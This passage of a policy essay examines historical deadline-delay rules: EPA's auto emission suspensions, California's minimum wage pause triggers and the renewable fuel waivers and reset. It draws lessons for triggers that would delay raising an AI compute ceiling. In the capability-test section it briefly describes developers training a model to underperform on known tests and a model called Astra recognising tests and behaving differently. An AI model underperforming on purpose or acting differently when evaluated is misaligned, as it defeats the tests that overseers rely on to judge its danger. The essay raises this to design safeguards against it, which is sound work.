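The court put no numbers on this comparison, but it has a simple form. Let p be the probability that manufacturers can meet the standard, and suppose a wrong refusal costs k times as much as a wrong suspension. Refusing has the lower expected cost only if

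p > k / (1 + k).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, EPA should refuse whenever compliance is more likely than not. If a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong suspension, EPA should refuse only when it is at least 80% sure that compliance is possible. In effect, Allen argues that k is small because EPA can correct a wrong refusal.

In practice, the comparison moved much of the burden of proof that Congress had placed on manufacturers to EPA. The companies had submitted test results showing that they could not yet comply, and the court held that this met their burden under the ordinary civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence. EPA then had to show that its method of prediction was reliable enough to outweigh the tests, and it had not done so.

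Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors. He would have let the companies challenge EPA's method before the agency decided, even if that added 30 days to the 60 the statute allowed.

The court's weakest assumption was that the delay would last one year. It stressed that its ruling did not support further suspensions and that a limited "safety valve" would make the 1976 deadline firmer. But it could not stop Congress from granting more time, and several modest delays in a row can do considerable harm.

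### Catalysts in California first

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, again on the last permitted day. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a hearing record that reprints his reasons, describes the technology's progress over the previous eleven months. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the 1975 limits and two almost did.

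This time EPA's staff tested their predictions with about 250,000 simulated results and counted only the models they were 95% confident would pass. On that basis, GM could meet the standards with at least 93% of its sales, Ford with 55%, American Motors and International Harvester with 26% each, and Chrysler with none. The industry's total was 66%, which Ruckelshaus considered too little to satisfy demand.

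He thought catalysts probably worked well enough, but the risk of fitting them to ten million cars in their first year of mass production decided the matter. If a part ran short or an assembly line failed, factories might have to stop. He would have discounted such warnings from carmakers alone, but two suppliers that stood to profit from selling catalysts gave the same warnings.

He therefore set two interim standards. The California standard, which covered about a tenth of national car sales, was strict enough to require catalysts on every new car, while most models sold elsewhere could comply without them.

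| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National standard, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim standard, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California interim standard, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Suspended standard, 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

A single intermediate national standard would have forced the companies with the dirtiest engines to use catalysts on most of their cars, while those with the cleanest engines might have needed none. The California rule made every company learn to mass-produce catalysts on a small scale, in a state that already had its own inspectors.

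EPA's staff expected the delay to make no measurable difference to hydrocarbon products in 21 of the 26 regions with the most difficult hydrocarbon problems. They expected the same for carbon monoxide in only 7 of 25 regions. The interim standards limited the harm but did not remove it. The economist White wrote in *The auto pollution muddle* (1973) that all parties promptly condemned the compromise.

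### How one year became six

In July 1973 EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year, moving it from 1976 to 1977, which restored the one-year gap between the two steps. The Arab oil embargo began in October, and officials started to treat clean-air rules as an obstacle to saving fuel. In a memo to President Nixon, *Clean Air Act Amendments*, Cole (1974) proposed extending the 1975 interim standards for two years. Congress extended them for one year, to cover 1976 models, and allowed EPA to suspend the new 1977 deadline for another year. The 1970 law had limited EPA to a single suspension, but it could not stop a later Congress from renewing the power.

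Russell Train, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus, used the suspension power in March 1975. Duval (1975), in *Train's Auto Emission Announcement*, told President Ford that Train had kept his decision from the White House beforehand. Time's *The Catalyst Backfires* put the cost of meeting the 1977 standards at another $445 a car, but Train gave neither energy nor the recession as a reason. He was worried about the catalysts that the schedule had brought into use. EPA had found that cars fitted with them gave off sulphuric acid mist, which it considered a potentially serious health hazard. Later measurements found much less of the mist than EPA had feared.

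President Ford then asked Congress to keep the existing standards for five more years, until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975). A bill to change the dates failed in the Senate in 1976. By the summer of 1977, manufacturers were about to start building 1978 models that did not meet the limits, and Congress had to change the law or let the assembly lines stop. The compromise that ended a three-week deadlock between the two houses kept the interim standards through 1979, then phased in stricter ones (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977).

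| Pollutant | Original limit | Original model year | Latest year if EPA used its one suspension | Model year in which the limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1976 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1976 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1977 | Phased in from 1994 to 1996 |

The 1977 law set a limit of 1.0 gram for nitrogen oxides from 1981 and kept 0.4 grams only as a research objective. Congress made the 0.4-gram limit binding again in 1990.

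### Whether the deadlines forced the technology

The timing suggests that the federal standards pushed carmakers to adopt new emission controls. Almost every manufacturer adopted catalytic converters for 1975 models, when the first interim standards took effect. They adopted the more advanced three-way converter, which also treats nitrogen oxides, around 1980 and 1981, when the next limits applied. Catalyst suppliers developed much of the technology, but they would have had few customers without the law. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026) calls the converter arguably the most important environmental technology ever invented, and reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970. It credits much of this to California's stricter rules, so the federal deadlines were not the only source of pressure.

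GM's experience also suggests that the industry had overstated the difficulty. A *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1975 recalled GM's claim two years earlier that catalysts on its 1975 models were out of the question. That account was somewhat unfair, since GM had supported using them in California. But by March 1975 GM had put catalysts on 85% of its cars, far more than the interim standards required. Because the catalyst cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for better mileage, and the fuel savings more than paid for the device. Factories kept running, so refusing the suspension in 1973 might have been less disastrous than Ruckelshaus feared, though GM was complying with limits more than three times as high as the original ones.

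The tight dates may also have favoured the quickest solution over the best one. Honda had developed an engine that easily met the 1975 limits without a catalyst, and the Academy judged it superior. American companies would have needed more than five years to retool their factories to build it, so they added catalytic converters to the engines they already made. Ruckelshaus answered that strict standards were the best way to help Honda, because buyers would soon see which engine worked better under them.

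It is harder to say whether the possibility of delay made companies try less hard. The third condition rewarded a manufacturer for not having the technology, and the good-faith condition was supposed to offset that incentive. Chrysler tested the good-faith condition, spending about a third as much on emission control, relative to sales, as Ford and GM. One of its own committee members complained that its efforts were too scattered. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, testified that Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because Engelhard had spoken up at the 1972 hearings. Ruckelshaus was "seriously troubled" by the spending, but the interim standards applied to Chrysler's cars as well. The only penalty available was to refuse the suspension, which was hard to do because it could have stopped Chrysler from selling cars at all.

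EPA also had trouble telling whether carmakers were unable to meet the standards or just reluctant to. The settlement of the 1969 conspiracy case barred them from sharing emissions research, and the historian Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, argues that this left an information vacuum. The agency had to subpoena test results and work out for itself what each company could do.

There is a good case on the other side, at least for the first suspension. Until April 1973 no manufacturer could count on getting one. Companies committed money to factories and tools before they had finished designing the catalysts, so they could still fit them to every 1975 car. The 1972 refusal probably contributed to this, even though the court found its reasoning inadequate. Without a suspension clause, the companies would have gone straight to Congress, which might have given them more than a year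 and demanded less in return.

The later delays look more harmful. National limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide stayed at their 1975 interim levels for five model years, and companies had learned that Congress would move a deadline they could not meet. The effect was probably greatest for nitrogen oxides. Technology that could meet the original limit was on sale by about 1980, but the limit did not take effect until the 1990s. The oil crisis and the recession would have weakened the schedule in any case, so the suspension clause is only partly to blame.

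### Interim limits and the cost of being wrong

When EPA suspended the 1975 standards, it had to set the strictest interim limits it thought achievable, and these still cut permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half compared with 1974. The equivalent for an AI ceiling would be a partial increase, which Larks's plan left open. A regulator could also let a few developers train at the next size under close inspection, much as Ruckelshaus tried out catalysts in California. The interim limits also made each further delay easier to accept, because nobody had to choose between the full standard and none. A partial increase could similarly make it easier to keep postponing the rest.

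Allen's argument about correcting mistakes supports the opposite conclusion for AI. An unnecessary delay in car standards caused pollution that nobody could undo, whereas a regulator that unnecessarily delays raising an AI ceiling can still raise it later, although the delay harms developers and people who would have used the models. Raising the ceiling too early is harder to correct because the larger models will already exist. In the formula, p becomes the probability that the larger models are safe, and k becomes how many times worse it is to raise the ceiling wrongly than to delay it wrongly. If k is 99, the regulator should be 99% sure that the larger models are safe before it raises the ceiling.

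An AI law could therefore copy the duty to set an interim limit and the independent scientific study, but it should not require whoever wants a delay to prove the case for it. That requirement made sense for carmakers because they wanted the delay and held the test data. AI developers also hold the data, but they want the ceiling to rise, so the same reasoning would require them to prove that raising it is safe.

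## California's power to pause minimum wage increases

California's 2016 minimum wage law let the governor postpone the next increase if employment and sales tax receipts had both fallen, or if the state expected a large enough budget deficit. These conditions were numerical, whereas the EPA had to judge whether carmakers had made good-faith efforts and whether effective technology existed before it could grant them a delay. In 2020 the conditions for a pause were met, but the governor let the increase go ahead.

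### Six steps to $15

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 3* (2016) raised the state minimum wage from $10 to $15 an hour. For employers with at least 26 workers, it rose to $10.50 in 2017 and $11 in 2018, then by a dollar each January until 2022. Smaller employers followed the same schedule a year later. Each step tightened the requirement on employers, so a pause would have helped them at the expense of their lowest-paid workers.

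The bill was an alternative to a union-backed ballot measure for a $15 wage. Its sponsors promoted the pause power as an improvement on that measure, according to CalChamber's *Conditions Right for Delay in Minimum Wage Increase* (2020). CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, thinks the bill probably would not have passed without the clause. That is plausible in the Senate, where the bill got 23 votes and needed 21. At the time, though, CalChamber opposed the bill and complained in *Minimum Wage Job Killer Goes to Governor* (2016) that the governor could choose not to use the power.

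### The two triggers

The economic trigger combined jobs and tax receipts:

(J_June < J_March or J_June < J_December) and T_new < T_old.

J is California's total nonfarm employment, seasonally adjusted. T is the state's cash receipts from sales and use tax, at a rate of 3.9375%, over the twelve months ending in June. Using the same rate for both years meant that a change in tax rates could not set off the trigger. A fall of any size counted.

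The deficit trigger applied if the state expected, in the current fiscal year or either of the next two, that

B < −0.01 × R,

where B is the balance of the Special Fund for Economic Uncertainties, the state's general reserve, and R is the revenue and transfers of its General Fund. With revenue of about $124 billion, roughly the level of 2019–20, the balance had to be more than $1.24 billion below zero. The forecast could include the cost of the next wage increase but not of later ones, so officials could not produce a deficit on paper by adding up the whole schedule.

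The state's Director of Finance had to certify by 28 July each year whether these conditions were met. If either trigger applied, the governor could notify the legislature by 1 August of a provisional decision to pause the next January's increase, and had to make a final decision on 1 September. This left a month for new evidence and objections, during which the governor could drop a proposed pause but not introduce one. If the governor had not given notice by 1 August, the January increase could not be paused even if the economy collapsed in the autumn.

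Under this shift rule, each pause lasted a year and delayed all later steps by a year. The governor could use the deficit trigger at most twice, but there was no limit on the economic trigger. A second pause needed no stronger evidence than the first, whereas the EU required stronger evidence for later extensions of its limits on migrant workers. The deficit trigger was probably limited because the governor's own finance department forecast the deficit, while the economic trigger relied on recorded jobs and tax receipts.

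In a recession both triggers could easily apply at once, and a governor who used the economic one would presumably still have both deficit pauses for later. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 863*, the governor could also suspend the phase-in of overtime pay for farm workers, but only after pausing the minimum wage increase on economic grounds.

### The decision in 2020

California lost 2.6 million jobs in March and April 2020, as Local News Matters (2020) reported, and had regained just over a quarter of them by June. Employment in June was still 11% below its February level, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2020), so the jobs condition for a pause was clearly met.

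The tax condition was much closer. When the pandemic arrived, sales tax revenue for the fiscal year was up 5.4% from the year before. By the end of June, the General Fund's share was 1.3% below the previous year's, according to the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *2019-20 Annual Report* (2021). This is the nearest published figure to the one the statute uses, though the calculation is not exactly the same.

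In a letter in late July, the Department of Finance found that "current economic and General Fund fiscal conditions" allowed a pause. The letter is quoted by CCGGA (2020), an association of Californian cotton growers and ginners, and its wording suggests that both triggers applied. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that economic conditions authorised him to suspend the increase, but declined to do so on 29 July.

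Newsom argued that a pause would hurt people who had already suffered more than their share. He noted in the California Governor's Office's *California Puts Money Back Into the Pockets of Millions of Working Californians* (2020) that many of them were working through the pandemic in childcare, hospitals, nursing homes and grocery shops. CalChamber had asked when anyone would ever use the power if not in a recession this severe, and warned that thousands of low-wage jobs might depend on a pause.

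There were reasonable arguments for and against a pause. Leisure and hospitality had lost about 40% of its jobs in one quarter, and a rise from $13 to $14 would add 7.7% to the wages of the lowest-paid workers at larger employers. But restaurants and bars had lost nearly half their taxable sales, so pausing the increase would have solved only a small part of their problem. The law also required any pause to cover every employer in the state, so Newsom couldn't help struggling firms without holding down pay at firms that were doing well. In the same quarter, sales at the largest retailers rose 15.1%, while sales at other retailers fell 20.8%.

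The increase took effect in January 2021, and the wage at larger employers reached $15 on schedule a year later. The pause power then expired without any governor having used it.

### Permission and obligation

California's trigger was permissive, so a pause required both bad statistics and a willing governor. A mandatory trigger would have stopped the 2021 increase whatever Newsom thought. The permissive trigger let a governor tell business lobbyists in a good year that the law did not allow a pause, while still leaving room in a bad year to consider factors the formula left out, such as who was doing the essential work.

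The governor could also correct for a misleading figure. Tax receipts fell 1.3% partly because the state had let businesses pay late, but a mandatory trigger would still have paused the minimum wage increase.

For a rising AI ceiling, the same arrangement would make delay harder than it should be. Suppose a test detects 80% of the cases in which the next step would be dangerous, and officials act on 70% of its warnings. A permissive trigger then stops

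0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56,

or 56% of the dangerous steps, while a mandatory one stops 80%. Officials would probably ignore warnings most often when the economic stakes were highest, and larger models are likely to be worth more money.

A law could make the delay automatic but let a named official lift it. The official could then overrule a faulty test, but would have to publish reasons for raising the ceiling. California's law required no explanation when a governor declined to pause, although Newsom gave one.

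### An increase that came early

The same law also required faster increases if inflation was high. Once the minimum wage reached $15 at all employers, it was to rise each year with a national price index, by at most 3.5%. But if inflation exceeded 7% in the first year that larger employers had to pay $15, this indexing would start a year early and smaller employers would lose their extra year.

Inflation was 7.9% over the twelve months to June 2022, according to Brightmine's *California Minimum Wage Increases to $15.50* (2022). The formula capped the increase at 3.5%, which gave a minimum wage of $15.525, rounded to $15.50 under the law. Smaller employers had expected their minimum wage to rise from $14 to $15 in January 2023, but it rose to $15.50, a single increase of 10.7%. Neither the governor nor the Director of Finance could prevent the increase.

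This clause would have interacted badly with a pause in 2020. Larger employers would have reached $15 in 2023 instead of 2022. By the middle of 2023 inflation on the same measure had fallen to about 6%, so the clause would not have applied. Under the statute's rules, wages would have run as follows:

| From January | Actual, 26 or more workers | Actual, smaller employers | After one pause, 26 or more workers | After one pause, smaller employers |
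|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.00 | $13.00 | $13.00 | $12.00 |
| 2022 | $15.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 | $13.00 |
| 2023 | $15.50 | $15.50 | $15.00 | $14.00 |
| 2024 | $16.00 | $16.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 2025 | $16.50 | $16.50 | $15.50 | $15.50 |

A one-year pause would therefore have delayed the $15.50 wage by two years. The shift rule would have moved every date back by a year, and the inflation clause, which covered only one year, would have missed the surge in prices it was written for. An AI law might similarly lower a compute ceiling automatically when algorithms improve unusually fast. Such a clause should apply every year, so that a delay cannot cause it to miss a period of fast improvement.

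### Triggers written after the bill arrived

In 2023 Newsom signed a separate law raising the minimum wage for most health care workers to $25 in stages. He signed it without a clear estimate of the cost, according to Local News Matters (2024). A month later, his finance department estimated the cost at about $4 billion for 2024–25. Half would come from the General Fund, because the state employs some of these workers and pays for many patients' care. By January 2024 he wanted a delay, but the law gave him no power to order one, so he had to negotiate with the legislature.

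The first increase was due in June 2024. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported that under a budget deal that month, the increase would start on 15 October if state revenue from July to September was at least 3% above projections. It also reported that the increase might otherwise start on 1 January. Waiting until January would cut the General Fund's cost to about $600 million, according to Fortune (2024).

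The legislation also included an administrative trigger. The wage would start 15 days after the state's health care department announced that it had begun collecting the data it needed to raise more money through a fee on hospitals. The department made that announcement on 1 October, and the wage took effect on 16 October.

The revenue trigger depended on a forecast, so a low one would have made it easier to meet. The administrative trigger depended on when a department under the governor began a task, which gave his administration considerable control over the timing, though the January date limited that control. Legislators wrote both triggers while trying to close a shortfall of about $47 billion, and both concerned the state's finances more than whether hospitals could afford the wage. The 2016 triggers were better designed, partly because the people who wrote them did not yet know who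 would benefit.

### Revised figures and late payments

Employment figures are hard for a governor to manipulate because they come from a survey run with the federal government, but the first estimates are often wrong. California initially reported a gain of 558,200 jobs for June 2020. In August, after Newsom had made his decision, the Center for Jobs and the Economy noted that officials had revised the gain to 542,500. The revision made no difference because the state was still down millions of jobs.

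In 2026 the state cut its jobs estimate for May by 18,700, which turned a gain of 3,100 into a loss of 15,600, according to the California Employment Development Department's *This month marks the lowest unemployment rate since May of 2024* (2026). Because any fall in jobs met the trigger's jobs condition, a revision of that size could have reversed the result in a year when employment was nearly flat. The trigger also required tax receipts to fall, which reduced that risk.

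Tax receipts had a different weakness, because the state could change when the money arrived. In spring 2020, Newsom's administration let most businesses file returns three months late and let smaller ones spread payments over a year. In July, just after the twelve-month window closed, sales tax receipts were $602 million above forecast. According to the California Department of Finance's *Economic Update* (2020), these receipts probably included a significant amount of delayed payments. The General Fund's sales tax revenue fell by only about $350 million over the twelve months, so on a rough comparison the deferrals may have decided whether the condition was met.

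A wider tax base had the opposite effect. From October 2019, online marketplaces had to collect tax on other firms' sales through their sites, and 38 companies that registered only as marketplaces reported more than $925 million in tax. The state would have received some of that money anyway, but receipts would probably have fallen further without the change. There is no sign that anyone planned either measure to affect the minimum wage. In any case, the deficit trigger appears to have given Newsom the power to pause the increase.

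The schedule also left little time for late publication. The June job figures came out on 17 July, eleven days before the finance director had to certify them, and the law had no rule for missing data. The figures described the second week of June, before a sharp rise in Covid-19 cases and more than six months before the wage increase they could have been used to stop.

### What a capability test would have to provide

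An AI trigger could take the same form, with a numerical limit on what the current models can do in a dangerous field such as hacking. If they exceeded it, the next rise in the ceiling would be delayed. The law would have to name the tests, the scoring method, and the computing power and outside tools each model could use. Otherwise, a company or agency could change the result by changing any of these.

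The limit would also need a margin for error. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks. Treating the tasks as independent, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.08,

so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. If the limit is 25%, the model passes on its score, but nobody can be confident that it is below the limit. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%. A cautious rule would raise the ceiling only if the top of the range was below the limit, which would also give developers a reason to support larger tests.

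No Californian employer could lower statewide employment enough to trigger a pause, but an AI developer controls the model whose score decides the outcome. The developer could train the model to score badly on a known test, or the model might recognise the test, as Astra often did, and behave differently. Evaluators would need full access to the model and, as in Larks's plan, tests that they updated and kept partly secret. They would then have to show that scores on the old and new tasks were comparable, which is much harder than comparing two years' tax receipts.

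An AI law could copy California's distinction between the two triggers by allowing any number of delays after a failed independent test but only a few based on the regulator's own forecast of danger. That would restrain an overcautious regulator, provided the tests were good. If they were often inconclusive, the regulator would soon use up its forecast-based delays, so a late or unclear result should keep the ceiling where it is without counting towards the limit.

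## Waivers of the US renewable fuel targets

Under the renewable fuel law that Congress passed in 2007, EPA must rewrite the targets for later years if it waives a large part of a target, or a smaller part two years running. California's minimum wage schedule had no such rule, so in a long recession a governor could have paused it year after year without anyone having to reconsider its later steps. EPA waived at least one target every year from 2010, but it did not rewrite the fuel schedule until 2022, the last year the schedule covered.

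The law requires companies to put growing amounts of renewable fuel, mainly corn ethanol, into the country's petrol and diesel. The scheduled volume rose from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2020), and EPA was to set the volumes after that. Of the 36 billion gallons, 21 billion had to be advanced biofuels, which cause lower greenhouse gas emissions than corn ethanol. Of that 21 billion, 16 billion had to be cellulosic fuel, made from sources such as switchgrass and farm waste. When Congress chose these figures, nobody was producing cellulosic fuel on a commercial scale.

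EPA converts each national volume into a percentage of the fuel that each refiner or importer supplies. If the target is 10 billion gallons and the country will use 100 billion gallons of transport fuel, each company's obligation is 10%. Companies can blend in the renewable fuel or buy credits from others, and they can save some spare credits for the following year. A waiver reduces refiners' obligations but also reduces demand for biofuel, so EPA faces an organised industry on each side of every waiver decision.

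### Three ways to lower a target

| Provision | Trigger | What EPA does |
|---|---|---|
| General waiver | The target would "severely harm" the economy or environment of a state, a region or the country, or there is an "inadequate domestic supply" | May lower the national volume |
| Cellulosic waiver | Projected cellulosic production is below the target | Must lower the cellulosic target to the volume it expects to be available, and may lower the advanced and total targets by up to the same amount |
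| Reset | EPA has waived at least 20% of a target two years running, or at least 50% in one year | Must rewrite that target for all later years, though not for any year before 2016 |

A state or a company bound by the targets can ask for a general waiver, or EPA can issue one on its own initiative. A general waiver lasts a year, and EPA can renew it. None of the provisions limits how many times it can be used.

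EPA refused the first major requests for a general waiver. In 2008, when corn prices were rising, Texas asked it to halve that year's 9-billion-gallon target to help livestock farmers, who buy corn for feed. EPA decided that the target itself had to cause severe harm, not just contribute to it. Ethanol was also profitable enough that refiners would probably have used about as much of it without a target. In 2012, after a severe drought, the governors of several states made similar requests. EPA refused again, estimating that a waiver would lower corn prices by only about 1% on average.

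Farmers were suffering in both years, but a waiver would have done little to help them, which is a good reason to refuse one. British scientists applied a similar test in 2021 when they asked how much good a longer lockdown would do. The test would be harder to apply to AI, because hackers might be doing serious damage with existing models before anyone had trained a larger one. A developer could then argue that raising the ceiling had not caused the harm.

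### Forecasts that aimed high

The cellulosic waiver depends on a forecast, which EPA must base on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) compares the forecasts for the first three years with actual output. The ruling leaves the 2012 output blank, so that figure comes from Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013).

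| Millions of gallons | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the law | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| EIA forecast | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| EPA forecast | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Actual production | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

(The targets count gallons by their energy content relative to ethanol, which makes the rows slightly inconsistent.)

EPA cut the targets by more than 90% each year but still required far more fuel than producers made. It said it had weighed the uncertainty against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry", since a low figure might depress the market. Refiners had to buy credits for fuel that didn't exist, and their trade association sued over the 2012 figure.

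The court ruled that a projection must take "neutral aim at accuracy". The program as a whole was meant to encourage new fuels, but this provision was a safety valve, and EPA could not use it to encourage them further. The judges accepted that governments may force companies to develop technology, as Congress had done with carmakers. Refiners, however, had no expertise in making cellulosic fuel and little influence over the companies that made it. The court objected that EPA's policy would fine refiners, who were the customers, when the fuel producers failed.

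A footnote in the ruling defines the bias more exactly. EPA may not choose a method in which the expected size of overestimates is greater than that of underestimates. If x is the projection and Y is actual production, the two are equal when

E[max(x − Y, 0)] = E[max(Y − x, 0)],

which is true only if x is the mean of Y. Suppose the only plant has a 30% chance of producing 10 million gallons and otherwise produces nothing. The neutral projection is 3 million gallons, although the plant will never produce that amount. Seven times out of ten, refiners would still owe fuel that nobody had made. Neutrality prevents EPA from tilting the forecast, but it doesn't protect refiners from a bad year.

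For an AI ceiling, a neutral forecast could be dangerous. Suppose testers think the next size of model has a 90% chance of completing 10% of a set of hacking tasks and a 10% chance of completing 80%. The mean is 17%. If the law delays the step only when the "projected" score exceeds 25%, the ceiling rises despite a 10% chance that the model will be very capable at hacking. A court might well overturn a regulator's decision to add a safety margin that the law does not mention. Drafters who want caution should therefore write it into the trigger, for example by requiring a delay whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 1%.

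### Fuel that was available but unwanted

By 2014 ethanol was plentiful, but drivers could not easily use more of it. Most American engines were not designed for petrol containing more than 10% ethanol, a limit known as the blend wall. EPA responded with its first use of the "inadequate domestic supply" waiver. The D.C. Circuit's *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) gives the resulting targets for total renewable fuel:

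| Billions of gallons | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the law | 18.15 | 20.5 | 22.25 |
| Cut under the cellulosic waiver | 1.08 | 2.62 | 3.64 |
| Cut for inadequate supply | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Final target | 16.28 | 16.93 | 18.11 |

EPA argued that "supply" meant the amount of fuel that reached consumers, which depended partly on how much they wanted and how many filling stations sold it. In the court's example, the target is 10 million gallons and producers can deliver all of it to refiners and blenders. Filling stations can offer drivers only 9 million, and drivers want only 8 million. EPA's reading would let the agency cut the target to 8 million even though the companies bound by the law had all the fuel they needed to comply.

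The court rejected this and struck down the 2016 cut. It reasoned that the supply that mattered was what was available to the refiners, importers and blenders who had to meet the target. Congress had mentioned "distribution capacity" separately from supply in other provisions, and had dropped those words from an earlier version of this waiver. The judges also thought that EPA had reversed the purpose of the law by using weak demand to lower targets that were meant to force demand up.

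EPA had a practical point, because forcing refiners to pay for fuel that cars can't burn is wasteful. But its reading would also have rewarded companies for not solving the problem. An oil company with its own filling stations could have put off installing pumps for higher blends, then cited the shortage as a reason for a lower target. The court noted that refiners in real difficulty had other protections, including the severe-harm waiver and the reset.

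A trigger for an AI delay could be similarly ambiguous. If a regulator could postpone a step because safeguards were "inadequate", developers might argue that good safeguards existed even though few companies used them. The regulator would probably care more about the safeguards in use, so the law should define "inadequate" in terms of those.

### A rewrite in the final year

EPA has had to defend almost every waiver in court. In *Sinclair Wyoming Refining Company LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit listed challenges to the targets for every year from 2010 to 2019. Biofuel producers usually argue that EPA has cut the targets too much, while refiners argue that it has cut them too little. In the 2024 case, producers wanted EPA to count leftover credits from the previous year as "available" cellulosic fuel, which would have added 38 million gallons to a 2020 target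 of 510 million. The court rejected this reading, partly because it might require EPA to raise a target under a provision that uses the word "reduce".

The reset should have made some of these annual disputes unnecessary. EPA met the condition for cellulosic fuel with its first waiver, which cut the 2010 target by 93.5%, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022). But the law barred rewriting the targets for years before 2016, so for six years the schedule contained targets that nobody expected the industry to meet. Congress may have wanted to reassure investors that the early targets were firm, but the bar can't have reassured them much, since EPA was cutting those targets every year.

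Advanced biofuels met the condition after EPA cut their targets by 28.8% for 2014 and 47.6% for 2015. Total renewable fuel met it after cuts of 25.8% for 2018 and 29% for 2019. The law gives EPA one year to write new targets after the condition is met. EPA published them in July 2022, about five and a half years late for advanced biofuels and two and a half years late for total renewable fuel.

By then EPA had only the targets for 2020 to 2022 left to rewrite. The next table compares the new totals with the lowest EPA could have set using the cellulosic waiver.

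| Billions of gallons | Target in the law | Lowest total under the cellulosic waiver | Total after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | 20.01 | 17.13 |
| 2021 | 33 | 20.06 | 18.84 |
| 2022 | 36 | 20.63 | 20.63 |

For 2020 and 2021, EPA set the totals at what companies had used, since it could no longer influence fuel use in those years. The reset let EPA set lower totals than the cellulosic waiver allowed, which helped refiners after the pandemic had reduced driving. Several governors had asked for a general waiver because of the pandemic, but EPA used the reset instead. For 2022, the reset produced the same total that the cellulosic waiver alone would have allowed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the cellulosic targets under the waiver and did not decide whether EPA could or should have set higher ones under the reset alone.

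The reset achieved little. It was supposed to replace an unrealistic schedule with a better one, but in two of its three years it only recorded what had already happened. A reset in 2016 would have given refiners and producers several years' notice of more believable targets, but EPA would have had to forecast cellulosic production up to 2022, and its forecasts had been poor even one year ahead. Annual waivers used more recent information but led to a new dispute each year.

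The fixed thresholds may also have mattered, because an agency that wants to avoid rewriting its schedule can look for a reason to keep a cut just below them. EPA first proposed 18.8 billion gallons for 2017, a cut of almost 22%. It then settled on 19.28 billion, a cut of 19.7%, just below the 20% threshold. EPA justified the increase by citing what the market could supply. If it had kept the proposal, the cut for 2018 would have triggered the reset a year earlier.

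Targets have been closer to actual production since the original schedule ended. EPA set a 2024 target of 1.09 billion cellulosic credits, the number it expected companies to generate (EPA, 2025), and later waived part of it when production fell slightly short. Most of the credits generated came from gas captured at landfills and farms, which EPA began to count as cellulosic in 2014, rather than from the liquid fuels Congress had imagined.

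### An AI ceiling postponed several times

California allows only two deficit-based pauses, while a reset allows any number of delays but makes repeated ones a reason to change the later steps. This suits an AI ceiling better if the danger is real, because the regulator can always delay again. It also gives developers a slower timetable they can plan around, which they may prefer to a faster one that the regulator postpones every December.

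The fuel law's percentage thresholds would not work for a ceiling that quadruples each year. A one-year delay puts the ceiling 75% below its original path, so a 50% threshold would force a reset at once. A threshold based on the number of delays or months would make more sense. For example, a reset could be required when the regulator postpones the same step a second time.

Take the earlier example, in which the ceiling starts at 10^27 FLOP in 2028, and suppose the regulator delays the January 2029 step by two years. A shift rule would keep the fourfold steps, which assumes that the planned pace was right and only the starting date was wrong. A reset could instead let the ceiling double each year:

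| In units of 10^27 FLOP | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift rule | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Reset to yearly doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Testers would then examine models only twice as large as the ones they had studied. Two failed rounds are some evidence that a fourfold step is too large.

When companies produced no cellulosic fuel two years in a row, the schedule was plainly wrong. A two-year delay to an AI step is weaker evidence of a bad schedule, because the cause might be that the models are dangerous, that the tests are too crude to clear a safe model, or that the regulator refuses everything. Smaller steps would help with the first problem, but the second calls for better tests and the third for a different regulator. An independent body should therefore have to report on why the step failed before any reset of the schedule, much as the National Academy of Sciences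 studied car emissions.

The regulator that ordered the delays should not have unlimited discretion over the new timetable either. When EPA resets a target, it must consider six broad groups of factors, from water quality to food prices, but the law doesn't set their relative weights, and the courts give EPA wide discretion to balance them. An AI regulator with that much discretion could slow the schedule so much that it amounted to a ban, or give in to developers and speed it up. A legislature could let the regulator slow the schedule within limits but require a legislative vote to speed it up.

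The law would also need to hold the ceiling constant while the regulator wrote the new schedule and courts heard challenges to it. EPA finished its rewrite years late, and it did not start restoring the 500 million gallons it had wrongly waived for 2016 until 2022, when it added 250 million gallons to the 2022 target. Because a constant ceiling would let a slow regulator pause scaling indefinitely, the task of rewriting the schedule should pass to the legislature if the regulator misses its deadline.

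## Whether governments and companies can bind themselves to a schedule

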